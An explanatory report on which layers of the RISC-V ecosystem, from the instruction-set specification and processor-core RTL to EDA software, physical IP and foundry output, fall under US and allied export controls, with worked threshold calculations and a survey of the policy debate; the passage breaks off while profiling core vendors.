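# Which layers of the RISC-V ecosystem can be export-controlled

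## The layers between an instruction set and a finished chip

RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is an open instruction set architecture (ISA), a public specification of the instructions, registers and behaviour that software may expect of a processor. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2010, and RISC-V International, a non-profit association in Switzerland, now maintains it. The other two leading instruction sets, x86 and Arm, are proprietary. Other companies have to license those two or buy processors based on them, while anyone may implement RISC-V without a licence fee, according to *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, a 2024 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Redmond, RISC-V International's chief executive at the time, wrote in 2024 that more than 13 billion RISC-V cores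 were on the market. A core is the design of one processor, and a single chip may hold many.

Besides the specification, a company that wants a working RISC-V chip needs a core, a way to test it, a compiler, software to turn the design into a physical layout, ready-made circuit blocks, and a factory. Different organisations hold these things and transfer them in different forms.

| Layer | What the chip designer receives | Who usually holds it |
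|---|---|---|
| ISA | Documents | RISC-V International, which publishes them |
| Core | Source code describing a circuit | Open-source groups; licensing companies such as SiFive and Andes; chip companies that write their own |
| Verification suite | Tests, reference models and checking tools | Core vendors, open-source projects, design-software companies |
| Toolchain | Programs: compiler, assembler, linker, debugger, libraries | Open-source projects, chiefly GCC and LLVM |
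| EDA software | Programs under licence | Mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA |
| Physical IP | Circuit blocks for one manufacturing process | Synopsys, Cadence, smaller specialists, foundries |
| Design services | Engineering work, often with factory capacity | Contract firms such as Global Unichip and Alchip in Taiwan or VeriSilicon in China |
| Foundry | Processed wafers | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC and others |

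### One instruction, from document to wafer

The instruction `vadd.vv` adds two lists of whole numbers, element by element. It belongs to the vector extension, the optional part of RISC-V for applying one operation to several numbers at once. The RVA23 profile, which specifies what a general-purpose 64-bit processor must support, makes that extension mandatory.

Its entry in RISC-V International's *"V" Standard Extension for Vector Operations, Version 1.0* is short. A programmer writes `vadd.vv vd, vs2, vs1, vm`, where `vs2` and `vs1` name the registers that hold the inputs, `vd` names the register for the result, and `vm` controls whether the processor skips some elements. For every position i, vd[i] = vs2[i] + vs1[i], and a sum too large for its element wraps around. The specification also fixes the bit pattern. To add registers 1 and 2 into register 3 without skipping anything, the processor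 must recognise these 32 bits:

`000000 1 00001 00010 000 00011 1010111`

The first six bits select addition, and the seventh turns skipping off. The remaining bits hold, in order, the two input registers, three bits for the operand type, the output register, and seven bits common to all vector arithmetic.

The specification still leaves much of the design open. A vector register may have any power-of-two width up to 65,536 bits, with a minimum of 128 for the version meant for application processors. A 128-bit register holds four 32-bit numbers, and a 1,024-bit register holds thirty-two. The specification also doesn't fix the number of adders. One core might have four adders and compute four sums at once, while a cheaper one might compute them one at a time with a single adder. Both would be correct RISC-V processors, but with very different speeds, sizes and power consumption.

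The core's designers settle these matters in RTL (register-transfer-level code), source code that describes a circuit's behaviour before it becomes a physical layout. For `vadd.vv`, they write a decoder that recognises the bit pattern, logic that reads the two registers, the adders, and a path for writing the result back, which together belong to the core's vector unit. Addition is easier to implement than handling interruptions and unused elements. If an interruption stops the instruction halfway, the core has to record which element it had reached and resume from there. It also has to handle elements beyond the end of the list, and the specification deliberately gives designers some choice in how to do this. A simple core can leave the old values in place, while in a larger core that moves data among hidden registers, overwriting them may take less work.

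Engineers then check the RTL with a verification suite. They simulate the core, run test programs on it, and compare its results with those of a reference model, a plain software version of the specification. For `vadd.vv`, the tests have to vary the element width (8, 16, 32 or 64 bits), force sums to overflow, skip elements, and interrupt the instruction midway. They should also check that the core reports an illegal instruction when the vector unit is switched off. Verification is harder where the specification allows more than one correct result. Under one setting, each element past the end of the list may either keep its old value or turn into all ones, and the choice may differ between elements and between runs. Two correct cores can therefore produce different results, and a test that requires an exact match will report bugs that do not exist. A real bug that the tests miss may appear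 only in the manufactured chip, when fixing it can require another manufacturing run.

Few programmers write `vadd.vv` by hand. They write a loop in a language such as C, and the toolchain's compiler translates it. Each pass of the compiled loop starts with an instruction that sets the element width and obtains the number of elements the core will process in that pass. The loop then loads that many numbers from each list, adds them and stores the sums. Within limits, the same compiled program runs on cores with different register widths. Programmers who want a specific vector instruction can request it from C through special compiler functions. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* dates the definition of these functions to April 2025. RISC-V International encourages compiler support for RISC-V but does not own the compilers, and the GCC and LLVM projects decide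 what RISC-V support to release.

Turning RTL into a layout takes electronic design automation (EDA) software. A synthesis tool replaces the plus sign in the RTL with a network of logic gates. Another program places the gates on the chip and draws the wires between them. A third program calculates whether a carry can travel through the adder within one clock cycle. If it cannot, engineers change the circuit or accept a slower clock. Other programs check the finished layout against the foundry's manufacturing rules.

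The gates come from a library of standard cells, small circuits that someone has already drawn and measured for one manufacturing process. These cells are part of the physical IP, together with larger blocks such as memory interfaces and high-speed links. The numbers that `vadd.vv` adds have to arrive from memory chips outside the processor, through an interface whose analogue circuits are difficult to design. A block drawn for one foundry's process will not normally work in another's, so designers who change foundry have to buy new physical IP or redesign what they have.

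Many companies have engineers who can write RTL but none who can do this physical work. They hire a design-service firm, which runs the EDA software on their RTL, fits in the physical IP and prepares the tape-out, the release of the finished layout to the foundry. The firm often books the factory capacity too, so the foundry may deal with the firm rather than its client. The foundry makes a set of masks from the layout and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon wafers. After packaging and testing, the chip can execute the 32-bit instruction above.

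### The standard, open cores and proprietary cores

People use "RISC-V" to mean the specification, cores that anyone may copy, or cores that companies sell under contract. When they argue about controlling it, they often switch between these meanings.

The RISC-V standard consists only of specifications. Himelstein (2023), in *RISC-V*, a post he wrote as RISC-V International's chief technology officer, compared it with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. He explained that the association publishes specifications and provides no hardware implementation because it does not want to favour one implementation over others. Redmond made the same distinction using Ethernet, which connects two machines without determining what either machine is. Both were speaking for an organisation that has reason to keep the standard separate from the products built on it, since it wants companies everywhere to keep contributing.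 But the distinction is easy to check in the association's library, which lists instruction manuals, profiles, and definitions of debugging and software interfaces, and no RTL.

The makers of an open core publish its RTL under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Himelstein named the OpenHW Group, the CHIPS Alliance and lowRISC as organisations that provide open implementations. XiangShan, a high-performance design from China, is also open. A company that licenses out a proprietary core does so under contract and can set conditions on who uses the RTL and for what. Some chip companies write cores for their own products and do not license them.

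Cores built on an open standard can be proprietary. *The RISC-V Instruction Set Manual, Volume I* (Waterman and Asanović, 2019) is released under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets readers copy and adapt the text if they give credit but does not oblige a company that designs a processor from the manual to publish its design. Companies may also add their own instructions, so a proprietary core can contain features that no public document describes. Himelstein noted that some of these additions later enter the standard.

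The commercially sensitive material is therefore in the cores. CSIS argued in *Sustaining Standards Leadership* that firms compete on what they build with RISC-V rather than on RISC-V itself, and said they can help write the standard without disclosing confidential designs. The vector specification defines exactly what `vadd.vv` must do, but a designer still has to find or write the circuit that does it.

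### The vocabulary of export control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of dual-use goods, software and technology (those with both civilian and military uses) and of many purely commercial items. *Part 772* of the EAR divides items into software, technology and commodities. Software is a collection of programs. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as engineering designs or computer-aided design files. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. A wafer is clearly a commodity and a compiler is software, but RTL is harder to classify because engineers write it much like a program to describe a circuit that someone will build.

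Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the subject (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the kind of item (D for software, E for technology). An item that falls under the EAR but has no entry on the list is labeled EAR99.

When an entry controls only "required" technology, it covers only the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product controlled at 400 MHz and above. If three production techniques together reach only 399 MHz, and adding two more raises that to 400 MHz or more, only those two are "required".

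An item is "subject to the EAR" when BIS has jurisdiction over it. BIS's *Part 734* covers everything in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are, apart from specific exclusions. It also covers foreign-made items that contain more than a minimum share of controlled US content. That minimum is generally 25 percent of the item's value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations, but for some products any amount is enough. Finally, it covers certain foreign "direct products", which a foreign company makes directly with specified technology or software, or in a plant that is itself such a product.

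The main exclusion for open projects covers published material. *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, excludes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting them on an open internet site. Some encryption software stays subject to the rules even after publication.

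Other controls depend on the customer. The Entity List names organisations that the US government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. According to BIS, an exporter needs a licence to send a listed organisation the items specified in its entry, in addition to any licence the control list already requires.

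### Two tests: legal reach and leverage

Legal reach is whether a government's rules apply to a layer at all. For the United States, the test is whether the item or activity is subject to the EAR. BIS warns against confusing this with needing a licence, since many items under its jurisdiction need no licence for most buyers. BIS can create a licence requirement for items under its jurisdiction by changing a control-list entry or adding a company to the Entity List. Part 734 of the EAR describes how far BIS has exercised its authority but expressly does not define the authority itself, so a future rule might reach a layer that the present rules do not. Other governments have their own regulations, which matter wherever a supplier is outside the United States.

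Leverage is how much a refusal at one layer would delay, degrade or stop a designer's chip, given the available substitutes. It depends first on the number of suppliers. If several companies in different countries sell the same thing, one government's refusal mostly sends the designer to a supplier in another country, unless the other governments also refuse.

The quality of the substitutes matters as much, because an alternative may exist and still delay the designer by a year or make the chip a third slower. US regulations have long included a test for substitutes called foreign availability. Under the criteria in the eCFR, officials assess whether an item is available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity to render the control ineffective, and of comparable quality. These criteria work well for machines and materials but less well for design work, where the substitute may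 be something the buyer's own engineers have yet to write.

A supplier also has to be able to enforce a refusal. A supplier that ships physical goods, or whose software requires a valid licence key, can withhold the goods or the key and has some record of who received them. A buyer can get a file that needs no key through a subsidiary, a reseller or a former employee, or hide behind another intermediary.

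The fourth condition is that the buyer has no lasting copy. Buyers who already have a core's complete RTL keep it after the supplier stops dealing with them, and lose only corrections and later versions. By contrast, a time-limited software licence expires, and the buyer needs new wafers for every batch of chips.

Strength in one of these conditions does not make up for the absence of another. For example, a sole supplier has little leverage over a customer who already owns a complete and adequate copy of the product. Leverage also depends on the buyer. A company with several hundred processor engineers can replace a licensed core in time, but a start-up with twenty may have to cancel the chip.

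## What the export rules say about each layer

An exporter starts with the control list to find out whether a sale to a Chinese customer needs a US licence. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, and the Commerce Country Chart shows which destinations each reason applies to. China has a mark under both national-security columns and none under anti-terrorism. If anti-terrorism is an entry's only reason for control, ordinary sales to China need no licence unless the buyer or the intended use triggers another rule.

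These entries are from *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR as it stood on 12 August 2026. BIS issued another chip rule on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists four changes: a licence requirement for data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of AI computing, wider licensing of AI chip exports to other countries, fewer ways for foundries to show that a chip is not an AI chip, and the formal removal of most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. None concerns the entries for processor cores or design software.

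The table shows roughly how the export rules treat each layer when a Chinese buyer is not on the Entity List and plans no military use. The classifications are likely ones, and a company that wants more certainty can ask BIS for a classification.

| Layer | Likely entry | Kind | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA specification | None (published) | Outside the EAR | No |
| Published RTL of an open core | None (published) | Outside the EAR | No |
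| Private RTL, strong vector or floating-point unit | 3E002 | Technology | Yes |
| Private RTL, simple core | 3E991 or EAR99 | Technology | No |
| Private RTL of an advanced AI chip | 3E001 | Technology | Yes |
| Commercial verification tools and compilers | 3D991 or EAR99 | Software | No |
| GCC and LLVM | None (published) | Outside the EAR | No |
| EDA software for the newest transistor type | 3D006 | Software | Yes |
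| EDA software for combining several dies | 3D992 | Software | Yes |
| Most other EDA software | 3D991, or 3D993 for multipatterning | Software | No under 3D991; 3D993 has special rules |
| Physical IP and layouts | 3E991, or 3E001 for controlled chips | Technology | Depends on the chip |
| Design services | No entry of their own | Service | Depends on the technology and the client |
| Foundry output | The finished chip's entry | Commodity | Depends on the chip and the client |

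### The specification and published RTL

The EAR exclude published material, which covers both the specification and the posted RTL of an open core. This holds however fast the core is, because the thresholds in 3E002 apply only to technology that is subject to the EAR. Even the RTL of a very wide vector unit is excluded if it is public. Because the files are not subject to the EAR, a company on the Entity List can download them without a licence.

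The exclusion covers particular files, not everything derived from them. If a US company takes an open core, improves its vector unit and doesn't publish the changes, they are subject to the EAR. Sending unreleased RTL to a Chinese partner is also risky, even if the company plans to publish it later. The eCFR section *Published* protects some material before publication, but only when the author submits it to the co-authors, editors or reviewers of a publication, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of open conferences. Universities have more freedom because BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also excludes technology that arises from fundamental research, provided that the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so.

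BIS has made exceptions to the rule on publication. One covers some encryption software and could matter for cores that implement RISC-V's optional encryption instructions, if RTL counts as software. Another covers files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make the frame or receiver of certain firearms. These files stay subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS could try to write a similar exception for processor RTL, but companies and universities in many countries have already copied the main open cores.

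### Private RTL under 3E002

For the unpublished RTL of a proprietary core, if it is of US origin or in the United States, 3E002 is the entry most likely to require a licence. It covers technology for developing or producing a microprocessor, microcomputer or microcontroller core whose arithmetic logic unit has an access width of 32 bits or more. That takes in practically every RISC-V core, since the smallest standard version of the instruction set is 32-bit. The core must also have at least one of these features:

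- 3E002.a: a "vector processor unit" that can perform "more than two calculations" at once on vectors of floating-point numbers of 32 bits or larger;
- 3E002.b: a design for "more than four 64-bit or larger 'floating-point' operation results per cycle";
- 3E002.c: a design for "more than eight 16-bit 'fixed-point' multiply-accumulate results per cycle".

Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point, and the entry excludes formats that hold only whole numbers. The entry also defines a vector processor unit more narrowly than everyday usage does. The core must have built-in vector instructions, a vector arithmetic unit, and "vector registers of at least 32 elements each".

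The entry has two exceptions. The first is technology for "multimedia extensions", which the entry does not define. Chip designers have long used the term for short-vector instructions that speed up sound and video, and a seller might argue that a small RISC-V vector unit does the same job. The second is for cores that use a manufacturing process of 0.130 micrometres or coarser and have no more than five metal layers. The 0.130-micrometre process dates from around 2001. This exception suits finished layouts better than RTL, because a customer can take RTL to a newer factory.

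The United States controls 3E002 technology for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, so exporting it to China requires a licence. Licence Exception TSR lets companies send it to many friendlier countries without one if the recipient gives written assurances, but China does not qualify. The requirement also applies inside the United States, where showing the technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company in California may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer on its staff can work on the RTL.

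RTL for a chip that would meet the thresholds of 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, falls under a separate technology entry, 3E001, and also needs a licence for China. A RISC-V core inside an AI accelerator can therefore be part of a controlled design even if the core alone would fall below the 3E002 threshold.

No entry expressly classifies RTL as technology or software, but the evidence favours technology. Part 772 of the EAR includes design data and layouts in "development", and RTL is design data for a circuit. The notes to 3D006, the entry for some EDA software, define RTL as a "design abstraction" that models a circuit, while the software in that entry is the tool that processes RTL. A note to 3E905, which covers factory processes, mentions layout files and then "any other technology" that engineers use to produce them, so BIS evidently regards the inputs to a layout as technology.

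The structure of the list also supports this reading. 3D001, the main entry for chip-development software, covers software for AI chips and several other kinds of component but does not include the paragraph that lists microprocessors. If RTL were software, the RTL of a fast general-purpose core would probably fall under 3D991, which requires no licence for ordinary Chinese buyers, and 3E002 would not cover the main product that core vendors sell. Programs that accompany the RTL, such as test programs and compiled simulation models, are easier to classify as software.

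### Counting results per cycle

Suppose a core has two 128-bit vector pipes, each able to finish one full-width operation per cycle, and vector registers of 128 bits.

Each of the core's two pipes handles 128 ÷ 32 = 4 numbers of 32 bits, so the core performs 2 × 4 = 8 calculations at once, well above the limit of two in 3E002.a. But each register also holds only four such numbers, far short of the 32 in the definition of a vector processor unit, so on a plain reading 3E002.a does not apply to this core. However, RISC-V's vector extension allows one instruction to treat eight registers as a group, and eight 128-bit registers hold exactly thirty-two 32-bit numbers. An official who counted the group as one register would find that the core met the definition.

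For 64-bit numbers, each pipe delivers 128 ÷ 64 = 2 results per cycle, and the core delivers 4. 3E002.b covers cores that deliver more than four, so ordinary additions or multiplications don't bring this core under it. If the core has a separate scalar floating-point unit that can finish a 64-bit operation in the same cycle, the total is 5 and the core needs a licence.

The count also depends on fused multiply-add, an instruction that calculates a × b + c and rounds once at the end. Chip companies usually advertise it as two operations, but 3E002 has no rule for counting it. If each fused multiply-add is one result, the core still produces 4 per cycle and stays within the limit. If the multiplication and the addition count separately, it produces 8 and exceeds the limit. The AI-chip entry, 3A090, counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. But 3E002.b refers to operation *results*, and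 3E002.c treats a whole multiply-accumulate as one result, so counting one result per fused multiply-add seems the better reading. A cautious vendor would still ask BIS before shipping.

The two pipes handle sixteen 16-bit numbers at once. RISC-V's standard vector extension has fixed-point multiplication and addition, but its combined multiply-accumulate instructions are for integers, which 3E002.c doesn't cover. A fixed-point multiply-accumulate therefore takes two instructions, so the core averages 8 per cycle, which again meets the limit without exceeding it. A vendor that added a custom instruction for both steps could reach 16 per cycle. BIS might also object that programmers often do fixed-point arithmetic with integer instructions and keep track of the binary point themselves.

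A scalar microcontroller core is much easier to classify. With no vector unit and one 32-bit floating-point unit, it performs one 32-bit calculation at a time, produces no 64-bit results and completes at most one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle. Even if a fused multiply-add counts as two operations, the core is well below every limit. Its private RTL is probably classified as EAR99 or as 3E991, the entry for technology behind ordinary electronic devices.

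| Count | Level for control | Scalar microcontroller core | Two 128-bit pipes | Two 256-bit pipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit calculations at once | More than 2 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 32-bit numbers in one vector register | At least 32, together with the row above | None | 4 | 8 |
| 64-bit results per cycle, fused multiply-add as one | More than 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 64-bit results per cycle, fused multiply-add as two | More than 4 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
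| 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulates per cycle | More than 8 | 1 at most | 8 | 16 |

Doubling the pipes to 256 bits puts the core over the 64-bit limit on either count. RVA23 does not require a wide vector unit, so a vendor can design a core that runs standard RISC-V software and stays below the limits in 3E002. Many vendors also sell configurable RTL that lets the customer choose the vector width. The same source files can then produce a core above or below the limit, so a careful exporter would classify them by the fastest version they can generate.

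The performance threshold is lower for military customers. Section 744.17, which CustomsMobile lists among the end-user rules, restricts certain microprocessors and their technology for "military end uses" and "military end users". It covers processors with a 32-bit or wider arithmetic unit that perform at least 5 GFLOPS (five billion floating-point operations per second). At 2 GHz, the core with two 128-bit pipes exceeds this threshold, performing 16 billion 32-bit operations per second even if each fused multiply-add counts as one operation. A microcontroller core at 400 MHz falls below the threshold because it performs less than one billion.

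### Verification tools, compilers and design software

Commercial simulators and test suites for ordinary processors are probably 3D991 software, which is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Exporting them to China needs no licence under the list alone. Because 3D001 does not cover microprocessors, this probably holds even for a test suite written for a core whose RTL is above the 3E002 limits. The suite's documentation, however, may contain 3E002 technology if it explains how the core's vector unit works. A test suite written specifically for a 3A090 AI chip would be 3D001 software and would need a licence.

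GCC and LLVM are published, so they are outside the EAR. A commercial compiler for ordinary processors is likely to be classified as 3D991 or EAR99, and the result for China is the same as for a simulator.

EDA software has stricter entries, but they cover only part of the market. Entry 3D006 covers software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. Foundries use these transistors in their newest processes, starting at about 3 nanometres at Samsung and 2 nanometres at TSMC. To be covered, the software must also be specially designed either to turn RTL into a layout file or to optimise power or timing. It is controlled for national security reasons, and exporting it to China requires a licence. 3D006 does not cover software for older transistor types, including the software a designer would need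 for most RISC-V microcontrollers.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, published on 5 December 2024, mainly concerned chipmaking equipment but also extended the controls on EDA software. 3D992 now covers software for combining several dies in one package, if it can both plan the dies' positions and design or simulate the dies and package together. Exporting it to China requires a licence. 3D993 covers EDA software designed or modified for multipatterning, in which a factory prints one layer of a chip in several exposures. Chinese foundries rely on this technique for their most advanced chips because they cannot buy the newest lithography machines. The 3D993 entry has no simple country column and instead refers exporters to a special regional-stability rule and to restrictions on particular factories and end uses, so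 they cannot tell from the entry alone whether a sale to a given Chinese customer needs a licence.

Under the same rule, a software key now has the same classification as the program it unlocks. If BIS puts a customer on the Entity List after the sale, later keys need an export licence even though the original software did not. The customer can keep the installed program, but the vendor can no longer freely renew a time-limited software licence. BIS can also impose requirements that are not in the list, as it did in 2025 when it suspended EDA sales to China for several weeks.

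### Physical IP and layouts

A layout is design information, and its entry depends mostly on the chip a factory will make from it. The layout of an ordinary RISC-V microcontroller is probably 3E991 technology, which China can receive without a licence. If the chip is an AI accelerator within 3A090, the layout is 3E001 technology. A separate entry for gate-all-around chips, 3E905, has a worldwide licence requirement, but it covers the manufacturing process and expressly excludes layout files and EDA tools.

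Foundries also give designers a process design kit, which describes what a particular process can make. 3E001 and 3E905 apply to such a kit only if it includes libraries for items in 3A001, the list's main entry for high-performance and specialised components. A plain standard-cell library of adders and logic gates can therefore usually be exported to China. Suppliers have to classify memory interfaces and high-speed links separately, by checking each block's performance.

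### Services by US persons

No ECCN covers engineering labour as such. When a design-service company in the United States sends a finished layout to a Chinese client, BIS treats the delivery as an export of technology. It treats advice the same way. If an American engineer explains to a Chinese customer how to build a vector unit above the 3E002 limits, and the explanation contains unpublished technology that the customer needs to reach those limits, the conversation requires a licence.

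Separate rules in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* cover items that are *not* subject to the EAR. A US person may need a licence to deliver or service such items, or to authorise their delivery, when the items will help develop or produce chips at certain Chinese factories. The main provision applies to factories that make advanced-node chips, which for logic chips means roughly the 16- and 14-nanometre generation or finer. Another applies to chipmaking items when the US person does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips.

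These provisions do not generally stop an American from working for a Chinese company that only designs RISC-V cores, because the company has no factory and its RTL may go to many foundries. An American manager there might still need a licence to approve sending a private layout to an advanced Chinese factory, because the factory would use it in production. The provisions do not cover published information. They also exempt Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain partner countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer.

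The military-intelligence rules are stricter. A US person may not support a Chinese military-intelligence organisation without a licence, and "support" includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist it. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. The exemption for published information applies only to the chip-factory provisions, so a US person who helped such an organisation adapt an open core would need a licence even though anyone may download the RTL.

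### Listed buyers and foreign-made products

The Entity List closes many of the gaps in the control list. Exporters generally need a licence to send a listed Chinese company anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. For example, a US vendor could not freely send such a company the private RTL of a small microcontroller core, a commercial simulator or a new software key.

The controls are weaker for subsidiaries of listed companies, which for now are not automatically subject to the same requirement. In September 2025 BIS extended the requirement to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by listed ones, but it suspended the change two months later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. A sale through a subsidiary may still be illegal if the exporter knows that the listed parent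 will receive the item.

BIS applies several versions of the foreign direct product rule, and a footnote to a company's Entity List entry shows which ones apply to it. Footnote 1 covers Huawei and many of its affiliates, and footnote 4 covers organisations connected with Chinese supercomputers. For these companies, the finished item's classification on the control list hardly matters. An item falls under the rule if it is a direct product of the specified technology or software, and a single essential piece of equipment in a foundry can bring the foundry's wafers under the rule.

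Suppose Huawei designs a small chip around a public RISC-V core and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. The RTL is outside the EAR, and the chip is too simple to need a licence for an ordinary Chinese buyer. But if the foundry uses equipment covered by the rule, the wafers are subject to the EAR because Huawei ordered them. They then need a US licence, even though the core is open and the wafers never enter the United States.

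The rule may also cover design files that a company outside the United States makes for Huawei. BIS includes both 3D991 and 3E002 among the entries whose direct products can count. A layout generated by a 3D991 synthesis and layout program is a fairly natural example. When BIS tightened the rule in May 2020, it mentioned semiconductor designs that Huawei makes with US software. It is harder to call handwritten RTL the direct product of a simulator that only tested it. 3D006 is not on the footnote 1 or footnote 4 list, so gate-all-around design software does not trigger these rules through that entry, though 3D991 or 3D993 software in the same design flow could.

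The version for advanced AI chips does not depend on the Entity List. It covers foreign-made 3A090 chips worldwide and the technology that China-based companies develop for producing the masks or wafers of such chips. A Chinese company's AI-chip layout can therefore become subject to the EAR because of the tools its engineers used, and sending it from China to a foundry abroad can require a US licence. Morrison Foerster noted that the November 2026 rule keeps this worldwide scope. Foundries must also presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise.

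The rule for Russia covers the whole country. A foreign-made chip bound for Russia is subject to the EAR if it falls under any entry on the control list and its maker used technology, software or equipment from the specified categories. So a simple RISC-V controller from Taiwan may need a US licence to be shipped to Russia, while an unlisted company in China can buy it freely.

### Controls in other countries

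The American control 3E002 comes from entry 3.E.2 of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries agree on lists of dual-use goods and technologies and then apply them under national law. The number 3E002 also appears in Annex I of the European Union's dual-use regulation and in the United Kingdom's control list. Taiwan is not a member, but its list of strategic high-tech commodities follows the EU's numbering. A British, Spanish or Taiwanese vendor of a strong vector core may therefore need its own government's permission to send the RTL to China, even if the design has no US content. Arm's refusal to license its fastest server cores to Alibaba in 2022 involved British as well as American controls.

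The gate-all-around software entry, 3D006, is also international. The Wassenaar members agreed on it in December 2021, and it appears on both the EU and British lists. By contrast, entries such as 3D991, 3D992 and 3D993 are American additions, so a vendor whose tools have no US connection may be free to sell a product that an American competitor cannot. The Wassenaar text excludes technology and software in the public domain, so open RTL is generally uncontrolled under the European and British lists too.

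Governments with matching control-list entries still decide licence applications separately, so one may approve a core that another would refuse.

China can restrict exports as well. Its commerce and science ministries maintain a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The catalogue describes many technologies in general terms and has no equivalent of 3E002's count of results per cycle, so officials would have to interpret its wording to decide whether it covers a particular processor core. They can also amend it quickly. In August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's US business, they added personalised recommendation algorithms. They could also add the private RTL of Chinese processor cores. A restriction on XiangShan would have less effect, because people outside China already have copies of its published RTL, but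 it could keep future versions from being published.

### Whether standards work is the only clear option

In January 2024, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined what the US government could do about RISC-V. Two months earlier, members of the House select committee on China had written to the Commerce Secretary, concerned that RISC-V would help Chinese companies get around chip controls. Feldgoise pointed out that the AI chips then subject to controls mostly used their makers' own instruction sets. RISC-V would matter more if general-purpose processors became fast enough to cross the control thresholds.

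Feldgoise argued that BIS could not restrict publication of the standard or Chinese participation in it, because RISC-V International operates in Switzerland. The agency's "only clear option" was to use controls on US persons to limit US companies' role in writing the standard. Feldgoise doubted that this would slow China much, since others would continue the work, and warned that American start-ups might move abroad and larger companies might return to proprietary instruction sets. The export controls on Huawei set a precedent in 2019 when they pushed American companies out of some telecommunications standards bodies, and BIS later had to write an exception to let them back in.

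This is largely right about the standard, but "clear" overstates how easily the present rules would fit. The US-person provisions on chips cover deliveries to factories and exclude published information. BIS attached them to its older controls on support for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that the activities could involve such support. To cover standards meetings, BIS would have to argue something similar about writing a processor specification or find another legal basis.

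Feldgoise's judgement is too narrow to describe RISC-V technology in general. BIS already requires licences for private RTL above the 3E002 limits, and it could lower those limits or add more Chinese designers to the Entity List. Feldgoise acknowledged that the controls reached chip architectures in "narrow circumstances", but those circumstances cover the product that a US vendor of fast vector cores most wants to sell.

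The existing rules also restrict what American engineers can disclose at standards meetings. BIS excludes technology released for a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish, but only if the technology is EAR99, is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belongs to a few encryption and spacecraft categories. 3E002 technology does not qualify. An American engineer may discuss what a vector instruction should do, but explaining the private circuit design of a fast vector unit to a Chinese member could require a licence. Redmond said that an earlier version of this exclusion, from September 2022, had resolved the problem for standards bodies and that RISC-V International complied with all export controls.

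CSIS and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, oppose pushing US companies out of RISC-V development. CSIS argued that the work exposes no confidential designs and that development would probably continue without American companies. Its figures support the second point, since 12 of RISC-V International's 24 premier members in 2025 were based in China and 9 in the United States.

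ITIF's *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024) predicted that a ban would split RISC-V into an American version and one for everyone else. Chip companies would have to design for both, and compiler developers would probably favour the larger market. American engineers would also no longer know why other members chose particular instructions. But US companies might instead keep using a standard they could no longer influence.

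ITIF went further and denied that participation changes China's ability to design chips. That is hard to reconcile with the time and licence fees an open standard saves. Feldgoise took a more moderate position in an interview for *Amid U.S.-China chip rivalry, open standard designers warn* (Feng, 2026), saying that RISC-V helps Chinese companies innovate faster but does not give them a finished design. ITIF also recognised that Washington has other means, since it can apply its existing controls on chip manufacturing to RISC-V chips as it does to any others.

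## Company records: who sells processor cores and what a licence delivers

Export officials can use 3E002 to keep the private RTL of a fast core from a Chinese designer. Only a few companies license RISC-V cores, though, and most of them are small. SiFive, the best-known American vendor, had revenue of about $38 million in 2023, and Andes Technology in Taiwan had just over $42 million in 2024. Arm, whose cores compete with theirs, had about $4 billion in the year to March 2025.

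| Vendor | Home | Owners | A high-end core |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiFive | United States | Private investors | P870, for servers |
| Andes | Taiwan, with a US design unit | Public shareholders | Cuzco, from the US unit |
| MIPS | United States | GlobalFoundries | P8700, for cars |
| Codasip | Germany | Private investors | X730, with extra memory protection |
| XuanTie | China | Alibaba | C930, for servers |
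| StarFive | China | Private investors | Dubhe-100, for servers |
| Nuclei | China | Private investors, including Xiaomi | UX line, 64-bit |

### SiFive and Andes

Krste Asanović, Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman, three of the Berkeley researchers who created RISC-V, founded SiFive in 2015. The company licenses designs and leaves the chipmaking to its customers, a model that The Next Web (2026) likened to Arm's. In 2023, SiFive had an operating loss of $113 million and spent about four dollars for every dollar it took in. It laid off about a fifth of its staff that October.

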